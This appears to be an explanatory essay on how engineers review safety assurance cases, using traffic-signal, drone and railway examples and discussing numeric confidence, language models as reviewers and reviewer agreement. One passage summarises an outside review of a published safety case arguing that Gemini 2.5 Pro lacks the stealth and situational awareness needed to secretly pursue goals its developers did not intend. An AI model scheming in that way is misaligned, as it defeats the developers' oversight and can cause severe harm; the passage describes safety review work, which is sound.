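Changing the design is better than arguing about how often the fault occurs. The monitor gets its own power supply and must keep a relay energised for the lights to run normally. If the monitor loses power, the relay releases and the lights start to flash. The team then repeats the tests on the new cabinet and marks the defeater as addressed. It should keep the card, or a later engineer may combine the two supplies again to save money.

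Relay contacts can weld together, so the change creates a new doubt, and technicians have to test the relay regularly. Gohar and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a real argument for a drone that avoids other aircraft using radar, a camera and radio position reports. The developers had assumed that three sensors gave redundancy. But when the sensors were miscalibrated, combining them made their shared errors worse, and the drone reacted late in two of eight test flights. The remedy on the card keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, but it isn't available on all the drones, and several sensors could still degrade together.

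### An operator assumed to respond in time

Claims about people need to be challenged in the same way. Suppose the city relies on the railway signaller to stop a train if a queue stands on the tracks near junction 41, and a train would reach the queue 90 seconds after it forms. Detection takes 4 seconds, sending the stop signal takes 2 and braking takes 50, which leaves the signaller 34 seconds to notice the alarm and act. In ten drills, the signaller always acted within 25 seconds.

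An undermining defeater is that the signallers knew a drill was coming. Unannounced drills on every shift would address this, but even 59 drills in a row without a failure would only support a failure rate below 1 in 20. The design change is to wire the queue detector to the railway signal, so that the signal turns red automatically and the signaller only decides when to release it. The case then no longer needs the claim about response time, but it does need one about false alarms, because a faulty detector could now stop every train on the line.

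### Reviewers who try to make the case fail

People who built a system are poorly placed to look for doubts like these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of outside review. It applies Assurance 2.0 to a case from outside infrastructure, which Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because that would take both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and the model lacks at least one of them.

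Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Leveson to counter the developers' confirmation bias. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. Two of them then each looked for defeaters in one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

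One supporting claim was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update, released without any stealth, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. This is a strong counterexample to the claim as written, although the outage was an accident and the safety case concerned deliberate sabotage. Their second example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion.

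Barrett and colleagues found substantial gaps with about four person-months of work, which is encouraging. But Google DeepMind's only involvement was to clarify the top claim and have a chance to comment on a draft, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team was testing. No second team reviewed the same case with a different method, so the exercise can't show how many faults the reviewers missed, or whether six experts without Assurance 2.0 would have found the same gaps.

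Payment can also bias a review, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the same developer has a reason to be lenient. The city could pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict, plus a bonus for each confirmed defeater, as software companies do when they pay outsiders to find security flaws. A flat bonus would encourage reviewers to submit dozens of trivial doubts, so the bonus should grow with the defeater's effect on the top claim. A reviewer would earn a lot for finding the shared power supply and almost nothing for finding a mislabelled diagram. Someone other than the developer or the reviewer would have to judge the effect.

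### Whether confidence can be a number

Engineers disagree about whether to put a figure on their confidence in an argument. This confidence is separate from the failure rate that the argument claims. For example, engineers might be 95 per cent sure that conflicting greens occur at a junction at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour.

The case for numbers is that a small doubt can outweigh everything else. Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent sure that the AI and the interlock fail independently, and otherwise expect the common fault described above:

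**0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour**

The average is six times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt. An engineer who wrote only "high confidence" might never notice the effect of that doubt.

Reviewers can also calculate how far to trust a test. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, without other information, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of lasting as long again. If engineers were already 95 per cent sure before the run that the system had no critical faults, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long. The city's 20-day trial would then support about another 200 days of operation. A city can therefore expand in stages, with each stage of trouble-free operation supporting a longer one.

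The objection is that nobody can check the 95 per cent, so the result in effect depends on how confident the engineers happened to feel. If they had said 99 per cent, the average would be 2 × 10⁻⁷. If they had said 80 per cent, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, ten times higher.

Combining such figures adds more trouble. Assurance 2.0 offers a simple default:

**doubt in a claim = sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it**

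If the three parts of C2.1 had doubts of 2, 2 and 5 per cent, C2.1 would have a doubt of 9 per cent. Adding the doubts is cautious, since the result holds even if they are related. The method becomes useless in a large case, because 100 claims with 1 per cent doubt each would leave no confidence. Multiplying the confidences would give 37 per cent, but this is valid only if the doubts are independent. Graydon and Holloway studied proposals for calculating confidence and questioned many of them, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge.

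Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh their evidence numerically but decided not to report the figures, because the estimates were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the exercise found it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but the results were not directly useful.

A supplier's experience supports the same conclusion. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 using Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities through a diagram. For its 2018 certification it switched to eliminative induction, which it thought made the case more honest. However, the company was judging its own work, and its auditors accepted cases made with both methods, so their approval is little evidence of which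 method finds more faults.

The two sides are fairly close. Assurance 2.0 uses numbers only once the argument is sound, mainly to balance effort across the case or to justify cheaper evidence for less critical systems. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats the view of Assurance 2.0's creators that no single measurement can capture confidence. Numbers seem most useful for finding the doubt that matters most, as they did with the common fault. It would be dangerous to use them as a pass mark, because a team that needed 95 per cent would soon find a way to produce that figure whether or not the evidence supported it.

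### Language models as reviewers

Thorough review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In November 2025, Yu and colleagues had four language models review four published assurance cases. The cases covered a lane-keeping system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts other vehicles' paths, a pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers, and a messaging server. The models checked each case for comprehensibility, correct structure, completeness, and weaknesses that could defeat the argument. The experiment used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

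One of the researchers then marked every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The table gives average marks for the most detailed prompt, which included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. "Coherent" mainly measures how well a review avoids made-up facts.

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
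| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The models' explanations were good, but the content was only moderately useful. A shorter prompt without the instructions or the sample worsened every model's overall average by 0.8 to 1.1 points. The models also marked the assurance cases, and in most set-ups their marks agreed no better than chance.

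The models found real faults in the pump's safety case but also made errors. Two claims in the case had the same label, G3, and one of them, that the pump prevents overdoses, had no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both found this gap, but Gemini wrongly reported that the other G3, about doses that are too small, had no support either. GPT-4.1 listed all five repeated labels in one of its reviews, and the models generally caught at least half. They sometimes missed claims with no evidence and often flagged problems with documents they had not been given.

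DeepSeek-R1 also produced a more interesting objection to the self-driving case. The case used the same test logs to support one claim about the design and another about operation, but the logs might not cover both. As with the city's shared power supply, two parts of the argument depend on one weak item.

Yu and colleagues did not have human experts review the same four cases for comparison. They also had no complete list of the cases' faults, so the scores reflect how good the reviews looked to one reader and don't measure what share of the faults a model finds. The models are well behind current ones, which may do much better. Repeating the experiment would take few resources, but no repeat seems to have appeared.

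### How well people review

Evidence about human reviewers is just as limited. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) comes closest to a test. It reanalysed ratings from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 172 defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers independently scored each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

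Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

**kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

The two reviewers gave the same mark to the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 per cent. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance alone would have produced 57 per cent agreement, and kappa was therefore slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any part of a defeater was 0.44, for the description of where the problem lay.

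The reviewers' disagreement is a reason not to let one person dismiss a doubt as too vague. Most of the disputes were over whether a point was generic or specific, so they don't show that experts disagree about serious faults. The reviewers were also judging doubts that a model had written, which is easier than finding doubts themselves.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the marking, and report that it agreed with each reviewer more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they tested it almost entirely on defeaters over which the reviewers had disagreed, so human agreement was bound to be low, which makes the software look better by comparison. On those defeaters, the software gave the reasons full marks in 86 of 92 cases, so it would filter out too few to save a reviewer much work.

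A better test of reviewers would be to plant known faults in a copy of an assurance case and count how many they find. No published study of assurance cases seems to have done this with human reviewers. Realistic faults may be hard to collect. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) found only six safety arguments with recorded defeaters, some of them by its own team, in a search covering twenty years.

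The city could run such a test by planting, say, 20 faults in its signal case, such as a test report for an old model or a conflict table with a missing pair. If a reviewer found 15, the true detection rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the city would need several reviewers or more faults before relying on the result. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every fault by objecting to every line. The city could use the same faults to compare people, a current language model, and people using the model.

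Planted faults resemble the ones that somebody has already thought of. To estimate how many others remain, the city can have two reviewers work separately and compare their lists:

**estimated total = faults A found × faults B found ÷ faults both found**

If reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10 and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, which suggests that they missed one. The formula assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't make the other more likely to find it. If neither reviewer knows anything about power supplies, both will miss the shared power supply and the estimate will be too low. Two copies of the same language model would probably miss even more of the same faults, so the second reviewer should be someone with different training, such as the technician who maintains the cabinets.
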